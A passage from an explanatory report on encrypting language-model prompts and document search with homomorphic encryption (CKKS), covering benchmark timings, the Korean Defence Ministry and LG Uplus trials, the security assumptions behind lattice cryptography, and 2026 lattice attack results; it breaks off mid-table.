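Changing the model avoids some of these difficulties. Rho and colleagues replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which calculates each share independently and so needs no division. But a model with different functions must be retrained, so developers can't simply take an existing model and encrypt its prompts. Another option is to use a different encryption scheme for the difficult functions. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses TFHE, which can look up a function's value in a table while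 the input stays encrypted.

### How long it takes to process a prompt

In 2025 a team from the Korean company DESILO and Hanyang University presented THOR, which runs BERT-Base, a 2018 Google model for classifying text. THOR took 602 seconds to process an encrypted passage of 128 tokens on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. Jayashankar and colleagues report that the same model takes 0.009 seconds without encryption on the same type of GPU, so encryption made it about 67,000 times slower.

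*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since run THOR's published method on one A100 in 24.6 seconds. Better software therefore made the method more than 24 times faster in about a year, though it is still about 2,700 times slower than the unencrypted model.

*EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that writes text. An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, reports that one pass through the model was more than 150 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Both runs were encrypted, so the figure measures the speedup from using a GPU, not how much encryption slows the model.

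The best results for Llama-3-8B date from 2026. All encrypted runs in this table had 128 encrypted tokens, and the times cover only prompt processing.

| Source | One H100 | Eight H100s | Other hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 370 s | 62 s | 43 s on eight B200s |
| Themis | 366 s | | |
| You and colleagues | 94.5 s | 25.3 s | 21.6 s on eight RTX PRO 6000s |
| Without encryption, from Jayashankar and colleagues | 0.03 s | | 0.02 s on one B200 |

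You et al. also cite a time of 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s for Sylph, the latest version of Park et al.'s system. Sylph is slightly faster than You et al.'s own system.

In a survey of the field this spring, *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) estimated that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Two of the single-H100 results fit that estimate, at about 12,000 times slower, while the newest is about 3,000 times slower. Using eight GPUs shortens the wait further but takes eight times the hardware.

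Jayashankar and colleagues argue that tens of seconds are acceptable when nobody is waiting for the result, such as when screening patients for genetic risks or sorting a law firm's documents. That is fair for a small number of inputs, but sorting 10,000 passages of 100 words at 43 seconds each would occupy eight B200 GPUs for five days. Giving each GPU its own passage would still take about three and a half days.

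Longer prompts are possible if most of the text is public. Park and colleagues' first version processed 4,096 tokens in about 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 gaming cards, a figure they got by measuring one layer and multiplying by 32. Only the last 128 tokens were encrypted, so the server could read the other 3,968. This suits a long public document followed by a short private question. It does not suit the hospital clerk, who has a long private file and a short question that could be public.

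### How much accuracy is lost

Encryption appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, although there is less evidence on accuracy than on speed. Jayashankar and colleagues found that their encrypted BERT-Base scored 69.3 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as the unencrypted model. They tested Llama-3-8B only on multiple-choice questions, because the standard tests need longer prompts. The survey *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) reports minimal losses for De Castro and colleagues' GPT-2 on three standard tests.

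Other results come from simulations. In a test without encryption on eight short samples, Themis's polynomials raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 12.67 to 12.79. The team ran the encrypted version three times on one prompt and got the expected next token each time.

Park and colleagues simulated errors of 1 part in 4,096 and found no change in perplexity. At 1 part in 512, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.13 to 6.33. Researchers probably rely on simulation partly because encrypted tests are slow. Even at 43 seconds per question, eight B200s would take about 12 hours to run 1,000 test questions.

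Al Badawi and colleagues also conclude that polynomial approximations preserve high accuracy in models up to the size of Llama-3-8B. However, only a fifth of the implementations in their survey ran an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. The others changed the model, left part of the prompt readable, or both, so their speeds do not always apply to the service a hospital would want.

### Faster hardware

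Most of the recent gains have come from better software on GPUs that anyone can buy. Memory is one of the main problems. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 terabytes once converted into polynomials. Their system exploits repetition in the converted weights to shrink them to 982 gigabytes, which is still about 60 times the 16 gigabytes the ordinary model takes up at two bytes per weight.

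Adding GPUs brings diminishing returns. In You and colleagues' tests, eight GPUs processed a Llama-3-8B prompt less than four times as fast as one. Many steps have to wait for earlier ones, and splitting the work more finely means moving more data between GPUs. Most CKKS software is also poorly matched to GPUs, according to *Zephyr* (Seo and Min, 2026). It uses 64-bit numbers, while modern GPUs are designed for 32-bit integers, so Seo and Min built a 32-bit version.

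Researchers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption. On smaller tasks, Jayashankar and colleagues' eight B200s roughly matched the CraterLake design and took up to 4.4 times as long as the fastest, Cinnamon. The chips' figures come from simulations, so real chips could be slower. Jayashankar and colleagues also say these designs can't run Llama-3-8B because the model doesn't fit in their memory.

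The American computing company Cornami and DESILO announced that they had deployed an encrypted language model with "real-world speed and accuracy" (Cornami, 2025). A press release is weak evidence for this, and the published GPU measurements are far below conversational speed.

### Writing an answer token by token

A model that classifies a passage runs once and returns a few numbers, but one that writes an answer runs once for every token it produces. This makes writing slower than classifying even without encryption, which adds further difficulties.

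The server first has to choose a token that it can't see. Llama-3-8B gives each of 128,256 possible tokens a score, and the simplest rule is to pick the highest. Finding it requires comparisons, which CKKS doesn't support. In *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025) developed CutMax, a polynomial method that is 24 to 35 times faster than earlier ones. Its output is an encrypted list with a 1 in the chosen token's place and 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies this list by the whole embedding table to get the chosen token's numbers, then feeds them into the next run without learning which token it chose.

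In practice the 1 and the 0s are only approximate. If two tokens have similar scores, the list might contain 0.9 and 0.1, and the next run would start from a blend of the two. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) addresses this instability, but its experiments ran without encryption because the computing budget was too small. Mistakes matter more in text generation than in classification because every later token depends on the earlier ones. The server also can't detect when the answer is complete, so it must generate a fixed number of tokens.

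Instead, the server could send the encrypted scores to the hospital's computer after each run, and that computer would decrypt them, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, object that this saves the server only 2.2 per cent of its time and keeps the user's computer online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens with GPT-2 small. But an office computer can easily stay on for an afternoon, and it could stop the process once the answer was complete. Waiting 4.72 hours for 16 tokens is a bigger problem than having to stay online.

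Lim and colleagues still described fully private text generation as an open challenge in their 2026 tutorial. Earlier systems had solved parts of the problem. *Cachemir* (2026), for example, keeps the keys and values of past tokens in an encrypted cache so the server doesn't have to recalculate them. According to Kanpak and Unat, however, its new tokens come from outside the encrypted computation.

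In October 2026, Kanpak and Unat presented the first system that runs the whole process on a GPU server with CKKS. On one H100, GPT-2 small took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and produce the first token, then 544 seconds for each later token. A 16-token answer, about a dozen words, would take roughly three and a half hours. Without an encrypted cache and their other improvements, each later token would have taken 4,715 seconds.

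The GPT-2 test used random weights, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the text. The correctness test used nanoGPT, a smaller model, with one prompt of each length from 40 to 52 tokens and two tokens generated from each. The encrypted model produced the same tokens as the unencrypted one for every length except 48, where it got the first token wrong.

Some of this slowness is probably avoidable. Each bootstrapping operation took Kanpak and Unat 368 milliseconds, while Jayashankar and colleagues needed 19.5 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. The two teams used different parameters, so the times are not strictly comparable, but a faster library would probably make bootstrapping much faster.

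Park and colleagues estimate 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s, again with most of the prompt public. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take almost an hour, not counting the time needed to choose each token.

Larger models would be slower still. Kanpak and Unat project that bootstrapping alone would take their software 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-70B, which has about nine times as many weights, would need 15,668 bootstrapping operations per token, which would take about 96 minutes at the speed they measured.

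## Encrypted document search and the Korean trials

An office that wants a language model to answer questions about its own files can encrypt only the search that finds the relevant files, then let the model read the results. This takes far less computation than encrypting the whole model. Two Korean trials, one for the Defence Ministry and one at LG Uplus, involve encrypted search. How much protection encrypted search gives depends largely on which computer the model runs on.

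### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model can draw only on its training data and its prompt, and a ministry's internal documents are normally in neither. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages in those documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

To prepare for this, a program splits the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). Llama's embedding table gives every token its own numbers, but here one vector represents a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too, finds the nearest stored vectors and copies their passages into the prompt.

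The search server can normally read both the stored vectors and the query. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, point to attacks that recover substantial parts of a text from its vector, even when the attacker can only submit texts to the embedding model and see the resulting vectors. An intruder in a hospital's search server could partly reconstruct patient records and see which conditions the doctors were looking up. Encrypting the documents but not their vectors would therefore leave much of the content exposed.

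### A search on encrypted numbers

The usual measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how much the text concerns health and one for how much it concerns money. (The numbers in real vectors have no such tidy meanings.) A question about the cost of an operation might be (3, 2), a hospital bill (2, 1) and a bank statement (−1, 2). The scores are

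bill: 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8

statement: 3 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 1

The toy encryption scheme with the secret 7 can do the same calculation on an encrypted question. Its ciphertexts for 3 and 2 were (123, 163) and (45, 514). To score the bill, the server doubles the first pair and adds the second, which gives (291, 840). The key holder decrypts this as

840 − 7 × 291 = −1,197 = 803 (modulo 1,000)

and divides by 100 to get 8.03. For the bank statement, the server doubles the second pair and subtracts the first. The result is (967, 865), which decrypts to 0.96. The bill is clearly the better match, and the server has learned neither the question nor the scores.

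In this example, the server could read the documents. That is fine if the server's operator owns the documents, and *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) encrypts only the query for this reason. A ministry that rents a server would want to encrypt the document vectors as well. The server then has to multiply ciphertexts by each other, which takes more computation.

Even so, encrypted search takes far less computation than running a language model under encryption. Comparing one query with a million passages takes 768 million multiplications if each vector has 768 numbers. Llama-3-8B needs about a trillion to process a 128-token prompt (8 billion weights times 128 tokens), and about 8 billion more for each token it generates.

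The number of levels matters even more. The multiplications in a dot product don't depend on one another, so the search needs only one level, however many passages there are. It has no softmax to approximate and doesn't need bootstrapping. The modulus can therefore be much shorter, which also saves space. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Interaction with Socratic Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted database takes a median of 5.8 times the storage of an unencrypted one. With a 1,500-bit modulus, the ratio was almost 190.

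### Picking the best matches

The server also has to find the highest scores, which is harder because CKKS can't compare numbers directly. In *GoldenRetriever*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that ranking 100 documents under encryption and extracting the best ones took 16,580 seconds per query, or more than four and a half hours, compared with 3.7 seconds without encryption.

Their own method replaces ranking with a threshold. A polynomial turns scores above the threshold into roughly 1 and scores below it into roughly 0. The server multiplies each document's token numbers by the result, so documents below the threshold become strings of zeros.

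"Roughly" is a problem here, because 0.98 times token number 50,000 is 49,000, a different word. The server therefore applies a second polynomial:

*f*(*x*) = 35*x*⁴ − 84*x*⁵ + 70*x*⁶ − 20*x*⁷

This is almost flat near 0 and 1, so it pulls nearby values towards them. It turns 0.98 into 0.999995, and the token number becomes 49,999.7, which rounds correctly to 50,000.

The threshold method took 1,052 seconds to search 100 documents and 4,361 seconds (about 73 minutes) to search 1,000, which is too slow to be practical. These tests ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, so there is room for improvement. The threshold also needs careful tuning, because the search missed half of the relevant documents at the highest setting Gao and colleagues tried.

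It is much faster to send the encrypted scores to the key holder, whose computer decrypts and sorts them. *Similarity-Based Retrieval over Homomorphic Encryption* describes this as the typical approach in earlier work. Bae and colleagues also use it. They can search a million encrypted records in under a second on ordinary processors and find more than 99 per cent of the five best matches. The page for their code, cloneisyou's *HEVEC*, gives a time of about 187 milliseconds.

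The key holder's computer then has to fetch the chosen records, and an ordinary request would show the server which ones they are. Bae and colleagues prevent this with private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record without revealing to the server which one it is. Their software also allows ordinary requests, so a careless developer could still reveal the choice.

### Who reads the passages

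Encrypted search only finds the passages. A language model still has to process them, and it does so in plaintext unless the model itself runs under encryption.

In Gao and colleagues' design, the model's server holds the secret key and decrypts the selected documents. The design hides the user's query from whoever runs the search server, which stores the documents in readable form. If the AI company runs the model, the design hides nothing important from it. The company could decrypt the query if the search server's operator passed it on.

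Bae and colleagues' system keeps the key and the decrypted records on the user's own device. A user might ask, "Why do I keep having fever?" A powerful cloud model receives only this question and returns advice on how to reason about it and further questions to look up, such as whether the user has travelled recently. The user's device searches the encrypted records for the answers, decrypts what it finds and passes it to a small Llama model with about a billion weights, which writes the reply.

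This combination scored 87.7 out of 100 on a test about long conversations, 7.1 points higher than GPT-4o alone and 23.1 points higher than the small model alone. The gains were smaller on a medical test. The design relies on the original question being harmless, which isn't always true. If the cloud company knows who is asking, a question about a recurring fever already reveals something about their health.

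A ministry could follow the same principle by renting a server for the encrypted search and running the language model on its own machines. If it sent the retrieved passages to a commercial chatbot instead, the chatbot's operator could read the text most relevant to an official's work. Encrypted search would still offer some protection, because an intruder on the search server would get only ciphertext and the chatbot company would see a few passages at a time instead of the whole archive.

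### Independent measurements

Kermarrec and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL ran four existing private vector search methods on the same hardware and text collection. The customer encrypts or disguises the vectors before uploading them, which is roughly what a ministry would need.

| Method | Times slower than ordinary search | What the server still learns |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | About 1 | Which passages resemble each other, and which part of the index a query concerns |
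| EMVP | 4 | Which part of the index a query concerns |
| BNTM | 22 | Which part of the index a query concerns |
| Tiptoe | 190, on a subset of 100,000 passages | Neither |

SAP only rescales the vectors and adds a little random noise, and a server that receives many similar queries can average the noise away. BNTM is slower than EMVP partly because it also lets the customer check that the server calculated the scores correctly, which homomorphic encryption alone does not allow.

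EMVP is probably the most encouraging result. On one ordinary server, it answered 12 queries per second from 8.8 million passages and found nine of the ten best matches on average. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also reports search times of seconds for collections of around a million passages. A company could therefore plausibly build an encrypted search fast enough for office use. But Kermarrec and colleagues did not test CKKS or any CryptoLab product, so their figures can't confirm CryptoLab's claims about its own system.

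HomomorphicEncryption.org publishes a benchmark for encrypted similarity search, the *FHE Benchmarking Suite*. It accepts closed-source software, so a company can take part without revealing its code. The suite's example program, which shows developers how the test works, took 47 to 65 seconds on the smallest dataset. A commercial product should be much faster.

### CryptoLab

CryptoLab develops and sells homomorphic encryption software. Its chief executive, Jung Hee Cheon (Cheon Jeong-hee in some English-language reports), is one of the four designers of CKKS. Cheon also belongs to the mathematics department of Seoul National University, and *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Jang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists both affiliations. In a 2022 recruitment notice, CryptoLab said it had licensed its software library, HEaaN, to IBM.

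The company has the expertise to build a good encrypted search, but some of the people who developed the technology also profit from selling it, which is a reason to want outside measurements.

Intellyx's *Heaan* (2026), an industry analyst's brief, describes enVector, a commercial product that uses CKKS to search encrypted vectors. The name Heaan suggests that enVector is CryptoLab's product. According to the *Python SDK for enVector* page on PyPI, a public catalogue of Python software, the customer's computer encrypts the vectors, and only that computer decrypts the search scores.

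An add-on, *LangChain Envector Integration*, connects enVector to LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications with language models. It stores each passage's text with its vector and returns the text in readable form. The customer chooses which model reads that text, so how well the system protects it depends partly on that choice. The add-on can't delete or change a single item, only the whole index, which would be awkward for an agency that had to erase one person's records.

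Nothing public shows that either Korean trial used enVector.

### The Defence Ministry trial

On 15 January 2026, CryptoLab announced that its project had come first among the Defence Ministry's 2025 "defence experimentation projects" and had won a citation from the minister. DigitalToday reported that the purpose was to find out whether the military could use AI in practice without leaking classified data.

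Venture Square's fuller account describes two tasks. In one, a RAG system searched encrypted defence documents and used them to generate answers. In the other, an encrypted model recognised objects for unmanned surveillance and border security.

CryptoLab said the delay was "virtually imperceptible" to users, but the announcement gives no response times. It also leaves out:

- how many documents the system searched, and whether any were really classified
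- what hardware and language model it used
- how often it found the right passage or gave the right answer
- who held the secret key

The announcement doesn't specify what stayed encrypted, either. The documents and their index were presumably encrypted during the search. The language model almost certainly worked on readable text, because encrypted models are far too slow to respond without a noticeable delay. CryptoLab also said it planned to protect data in "military LLM environments" next. Object recognition is a better candidate for full encryption, since the models can be small and run only once per image, but there are no figures for that task.

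The most important missing detail is therefore where the language model ran. CryptoLab said the trial gave the military a basis for using civilian clouds and AI models without exposing secrets. That could well be true if the cloud handled only the encrypted search and the military ran the language model. If the model also ran in the cloud, its operator could probably have read passages from defence documents.

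First place suggests that the judges preferred this project to the others that year, but it doesn't show how well the system worked. All the technical claims come from CryptoLab, and the ministry does not appear to have published its own evaluation, so outsiders can't currently assess the trial.

The military has other chatbots that avoid the problem by running on its own computers. *RAG를 활용한 국방 데이터 검색 AI 구축 사례 연구* (Jeong, 2026) describes a RAG system for defence documents on a closed network. The ministry's computing centre, the 국방전산정보원, built a chatbot for financial administration with its own GPUs and a small open-source model, and reported 90 per cent accuracy in testing. That figure is hard to interpret without details of the test, but CryptoLab's announcement gives no accuracy figure.

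### The LG Uplus trial

LG Uplus and CryptoLab presented their proof of concept at a press briefing in Barcelona, and Korean media reported it on 10 March 2026, four weeks before the seminar. The proof of concept covers ixi-O, an AI assistant for phone calls, and the AI contact centre that handles customers' enquiries.

The ixi-O app turns calls into text on the customer's phone. Under the new system, it would store the text in encrypted form and let the customer search for keywords without decrypting it. A hacker who copied the data off the phone would get only ciphertext, according to Park Jun-ho (2026), in *LGU+, AI 서비스에 동형암호 적용한다*.

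Ordinary encryption would also give the hacker only ciphertext if the key stayed on the phone. Homomorphic encryption becomes useful if a server does the searching, for example because the customer keeps years of calls in the cloud. The companies have not said where the search takes place. The app also needs the actual audio to transcribe a call, so this step presumably remains unencrypted.

LG Uplus wants its contact centre to store customers' personal details and complaints in encrypted form and analyse them in bulk without decrypting them. This looks like a good use of homomorphic encryption, since counting and comparing records takes much less computation than generating text. But a human or AI agent usually has to read a customer's details to answer them, so the centre would still need to decrypt some records.

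LG Uplus said the technology could "fundamentally block" the damage from hacking, DigitalToday reported. The company argued that many firms find existing encryption too inconvenient to use, and that hackers target the data these firms leave unencrypted. If so, a system that lets staff work with encrypted data could help by making firms more willing to encrypt it. Blocking the damage completely would also require keeping hackers from getting the key or reaching the records while they are decrypted.

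Cheon said the work with LG Uplus had confirmed that homomorphic encryption was feasible in real services. The trial was still running at the time, and the March reports contain no search times, error rates or costs, so they don't provide enough evidence to judge his claim.

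## What the encryption guarantees and what it rests on

A hacker who steals homomorphic ciphertexts but not the secret key learns nothing useful about the plaintexts if a certain lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. These conditions don't hold in several fairly ordinary situations.

### What "learns nothing" means

Cryptographers define the guarantee with a game. An attacker picks two messages of the same length, such as "cancer" and "asthma". The key holder tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext. The attacker, who also has the public key and the evaluation keys, has to say which message it contains. Pure guesswork succeeds half the time. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power, the quantity

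|Pr(right answer) − ½|

is too small to matter.

In this test, the attacker can encrypt both words with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext, so a scheme that always encrypted "cancer" the same way would fail. The toy scheme's random number *a* and noise *e* prevent this by producing a different ciphertext each time. The test also covers partial leaks, because an attacker who worked out even one letter of a diagnosis could use it to win the game.

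The evaluation keys contain the secret key encrypted under itself, and the usual security proof doesn't cover messages that depend on the key. Cryptographers therefore make an extra assumption, called circular security, that sharing such encryptions is safe. This assumption is unproven for CKKS, but no known attack exploits it.

### Learning with errors

The problem underneath is called learning with errors (LWE). Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, introduces it with three equations modulo 11:

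5*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ = 5

*s*₁ − 3*s*₂ = 4

4*s*₁ + 7*s*₂ = 7

School algebra gives *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 3. Ngo then adds a small error to some of the equations, so that the right-hand sides become 6, 4 and 6. The same algebra on the first two equations now gives 8 and 5, which doesn't fit the third equation. Trying all 121 possible pairs finds five that fit all three equations to within 1, including the correct pair, 2 and 3. More equations would rule out the other four.

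With tens of thousands of unknowns, nobody can try every combination. Solving the equations with algebra fails too, because combining them also combines their errors, which soon grow large enough to hide the answer.

Each ciphertext in the toy scheme is one of these noisy equations with a message *m* added: *b* = 7*a* + *e* + 100*m*. The core of the security proof is that if nobody can tell 7*a* + *e* from a random number, then adding 100*m* gives a number that also looks random, so the ciphertext reveals nothing about *m*.

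A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. Solving LWE means finding the grid point nearest to a given point that lies slightly off the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known methods for plain LWE take exponential time. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that an efficient way to solve random LWE problems would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of some well-studied lattice problems. Nobody has proved that those lattice problems are hard, and the evidence that they are is that many people have tried to solve them and failed.

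CKKS uses the ring version, Ring-LWE, in which polynomials replace the separate numbers. Suppose *X*² = −1, and multiply a known polynomial by a secret one:

(5 + 2*X*)(*s*₀ + *s*₁*X*) = (5*s*₀ − 2*s*₁) + (2*s*₀ + 5*s*₁)*X*

The numbers 5 and 2 have produced two equations instead of one. A known polynomial with 65,536 coefficients produces 65,536 equations and takes up about 12 MB at 1,500 bits per coefficient. Plain LWE would need new coefficients for every equation, 4.3 billion in all, or about 805 GB. The ring version makes homomorphic encryption usable, but its equations follow a pattern that an attacker might be able to exploit.

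### If someone steals the key

Anyone who steals the secret key can decrypt everything encrypted under it, including ciphertexts copied years earlier. The key is harder to protect in the fast form of encrypted document search, where it has to stay accessible because the key holder's computer decrypts scores for every query.

One remedy is to split it. The toy secret 7 can be divided into two shares, 321 and 686, which add up to 7 modulo 1,000. Either share on its own is just a random number. To decrypt the earlier sum (168, 677), each share's holder multiplies it by 168, which gives 928 and 248, and the office subtracts both from 677:

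677 − 928 − 248 = −499 = 501 (modulo 1,000)

The result is again 501, and nobody had to reassemble the key. Each holder has to add a little noise to their part before revealing it, because anyone who saw the exact value, 928, could narrow that holder's key share down to eight possibilities.

Other versions let any two of three holders decrypt, so losing one share doesn't make the data unreadable. But several machines have to take part in every decryption. Splitting the key also achieves little if the same administrator runs all the machines, since an intruder with that person's password would get every share.

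Another remedy is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. An intruder who takes over the office network could still send the device decryption requests but couldn't copy the key, and the device can log and limit requests. A CKKS secret key is small enough to store in such a device, at about 16 kB, but most of these devices were designed for conventional ciphers. An office might therefore have to store the CKKS key in encrypted form and, for each use, load it into an ordinary computer's memory, where an intruder could copy it.

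### Sharing CKKS results can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio (2021) found in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that the noise CKKS leaves in its decrypted answers contains information about the key.

The toy ciphertext (123, 163) decrypts to 302, or 3.02 after dividing by the scale. Someone who has the ciphertext and learns the full 3.02 can write

163 − 123*s* = 302 (modulo 1,000)

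and the only solution is 7, the secret key. Someone who learned only the rounded answer, 3, would still have five possible secrets to choose from.

Li and Micciancio recovered complete keys from the major open-source libraries of the time, using decrypted results such as averages and variances. Their attack doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only attackers who never see a decrypted result. In the hospital example, the clerk is safe as long as the decrypted answer stays in the hospital. A hospital that computed a statistic on a rented server and then published it to many decimal places would be at risk, because the server's operator has the matching ciphertext.

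The hospital can defend against this by adding random noise to a result before sharing it. If it adds a random number between −20 and 20 to 302, it might share 3.15, from which an attacker learns no more than from the rounded 3. But it might also draw 20 and share 3.22. If the original noise is never more than 2, only 302 could have produced that result, so the key still leaks. The hospital therefore has to draw the added noise from a range far wider than the scheme's own error, which makes the shared results less precise. It also has to limit how many results it shares, because each one gives the attacker another chance.

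Developers can add too little noise. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues showed in 2024 that keys could still leak when software based the added noise on typical errors instead of the worst case. Exact schemes have a related problem if the noise grows large enough to change an answer. In the toy scheme, an attacker who sees 26 encryptions of 0 decrypt to 1 learns that their total noise reached 50. In 2024 Cheon, CryptoLab's chief executive, and several colleagues used such failures to attack exact schemes.

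### If the server doesn't do what it should

The encryption doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The AI company could run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the hospital paid for. An intruder on the server could replace the real answer with an encryption of something else, since anyone with the public key can encrypt data.

A dishonest server can even find the key from the clerk's reactions. In the toy scheme, it could send the pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on instead of answers. The pair (7, 0) decrypts to −49, which rounds to 0 after division by 100, but (8, 0) decrypts to −56, which rounds to −1. If the clerk first complains about a strange answer on the eighth attempt, the secret must be 7 or −7. Real schemes have much larger secrets, but the same principle applies. The hospital's software should therefore not reveal to the server what its replies decrypted to, including through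 automatic error messages and retries.

Verifiable computation is the thorough solution. The server attaches a short mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the ciphertexts it received, and the hospital's computer checks the proof much faster than it could repeat the work. Producing the proof is slow. In 2024 Louis Tremblay Thibault and Michael Walter needed about 20 minutes on a large server to prove a single TFHE bootstrapping operation, which normally takes milliseconds to run. Checking the proof took less than 10 milliseconds. Proof software has probably improved since then, but at 20 minutes each, the 15,668 bootstrapping operations that Kanpak and Unat projected for one Llama-3-70B token would take about seven months to prove, and CKKS bootstrapping is a bigger computation than TFHE's.

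Cheaper checks can catch some cheating. The hospital could mix in questions whose answers it already knows, and the server couldn't tell them from real ones by reading them. If the server cheated on a tenth of all requests, 20 test questions would expose it about 88 per cent of the time, but they would probably miss an intruder who altered a single reply. The hospital could also send the same ciphertexts to two independent companies and compare the results, at twice the price.

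### What the answer itself reveals

Homomorphic encryption does nothing about what the finished answer tells the person who decrypts it.

Results calculated under encryption can still reveal individual records to the people who read them. Suppose a company lets an analyst see only the average salary in a team. Ten people earn an average of 52 million won, and after one of them leaves, the average is 50 million. The total has fallen from 520 million to 450 million, so the person who left earned 70 million won. The usual remedies are to refuse questions about small groups, limit how many questions one person can ask, or make the answers slightly less precise. LG Uplus would need such rules for its bulk analysis of customer complaints if the results went to people who weren't allowed to see the complaints. A language model fine-tuned on encrypted hospital reports might repeat parts of them to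 anyone permitted to read its answers.

The AI company's confidential information can leak too. If the hospital encrypts a 0 with noise 2 and the server multiplies it by a confidential weight of 3, the decrypted answer is 0.06. The hospital knows its own noise, so it can work out the weight. The company can prevent this by adding noise to the answer before sending it back.

### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

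All these remedies depend on the lattice problem staying hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal research version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack, while the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

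The attack works on polynomials in which *X*ⁿ = −1 and *n* is a power of 2, the type CKKS uses. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, says the attack covers some versions of Ring-LWE and of Module-LWE. Module-LWE lies between the plain and ring versions of LWE, since its secret consists of several short polynomials instead of one long one. The US standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and digital signatures (ML-DSA) use Module-LWE.

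Leaving out some smaller factors, CIRG gives the attack's running time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where *k*, the rank, is the number of polynomials and poly(*k*) is some fixed power of it or a sum of such powers. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial growth in *n*. With *k* fixed, the number of digits in the running time grows with the square of log *n*. Going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 65,536 doubles the logarithm, so the number of digits roughly quadruples. Under an exponential attack it would grow 256-fold.

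The attack is still far too slow to be practical at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and older attacks on them need much less computation. CIRG expects improvements in the near future. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems for conventional computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE.

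Experts differ on how worried to be. Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that nobody can consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers any longer, since researchers often reduce the computation an impractical attack needs. He added in a later update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation a higher rank requires. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

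The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he calls the result completely theoretical and finds it mildly reassuring that AI companies have examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse. These views are compatible if Aaronson is talking about theory and Valsorda about systems in use. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their move to them. It also said it was urgent to re-evaluate existing projections in light of AI's progress.

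A separate line of attack needs no quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), dated 21 November, was written by ChatGPT with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It derives an attack on Ring-LWE that runs in slightly less than exponential time when the secrets are made of 0s and 1s, and extends it to other secrets under further conditions. The derivation relies on a theorem from other recent preprints, and the document does not claim that the attack is practical. The attack divides the exponent by the square root of a logarithm, which is a factor of roughly 4 at CKKS's size, and the method's overheads could easily cancel out that saving.

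### What this means for CKKS

Neither CIRG nor NIST says what the results mean for homomorphic encryption. CIRG asks only whether improved attacks would threaten "other practical structured-lattice systems". NIST's confidence applies to its own standards, which include no homomorphic scheme. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped devise the game-based definition of security and co-founded the homomorphic encryption company Duality Technologies, responded on 4 December with the article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. That is reasonable, but CKKS users also need an estimate for their own settings, and nobody appears to have published one.

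The estimates for ML-KEM don't carry over, because the two schemes use very different numbers.

| | ML-KEM | CKKS, with typical settings for language models |
|---|---|---|
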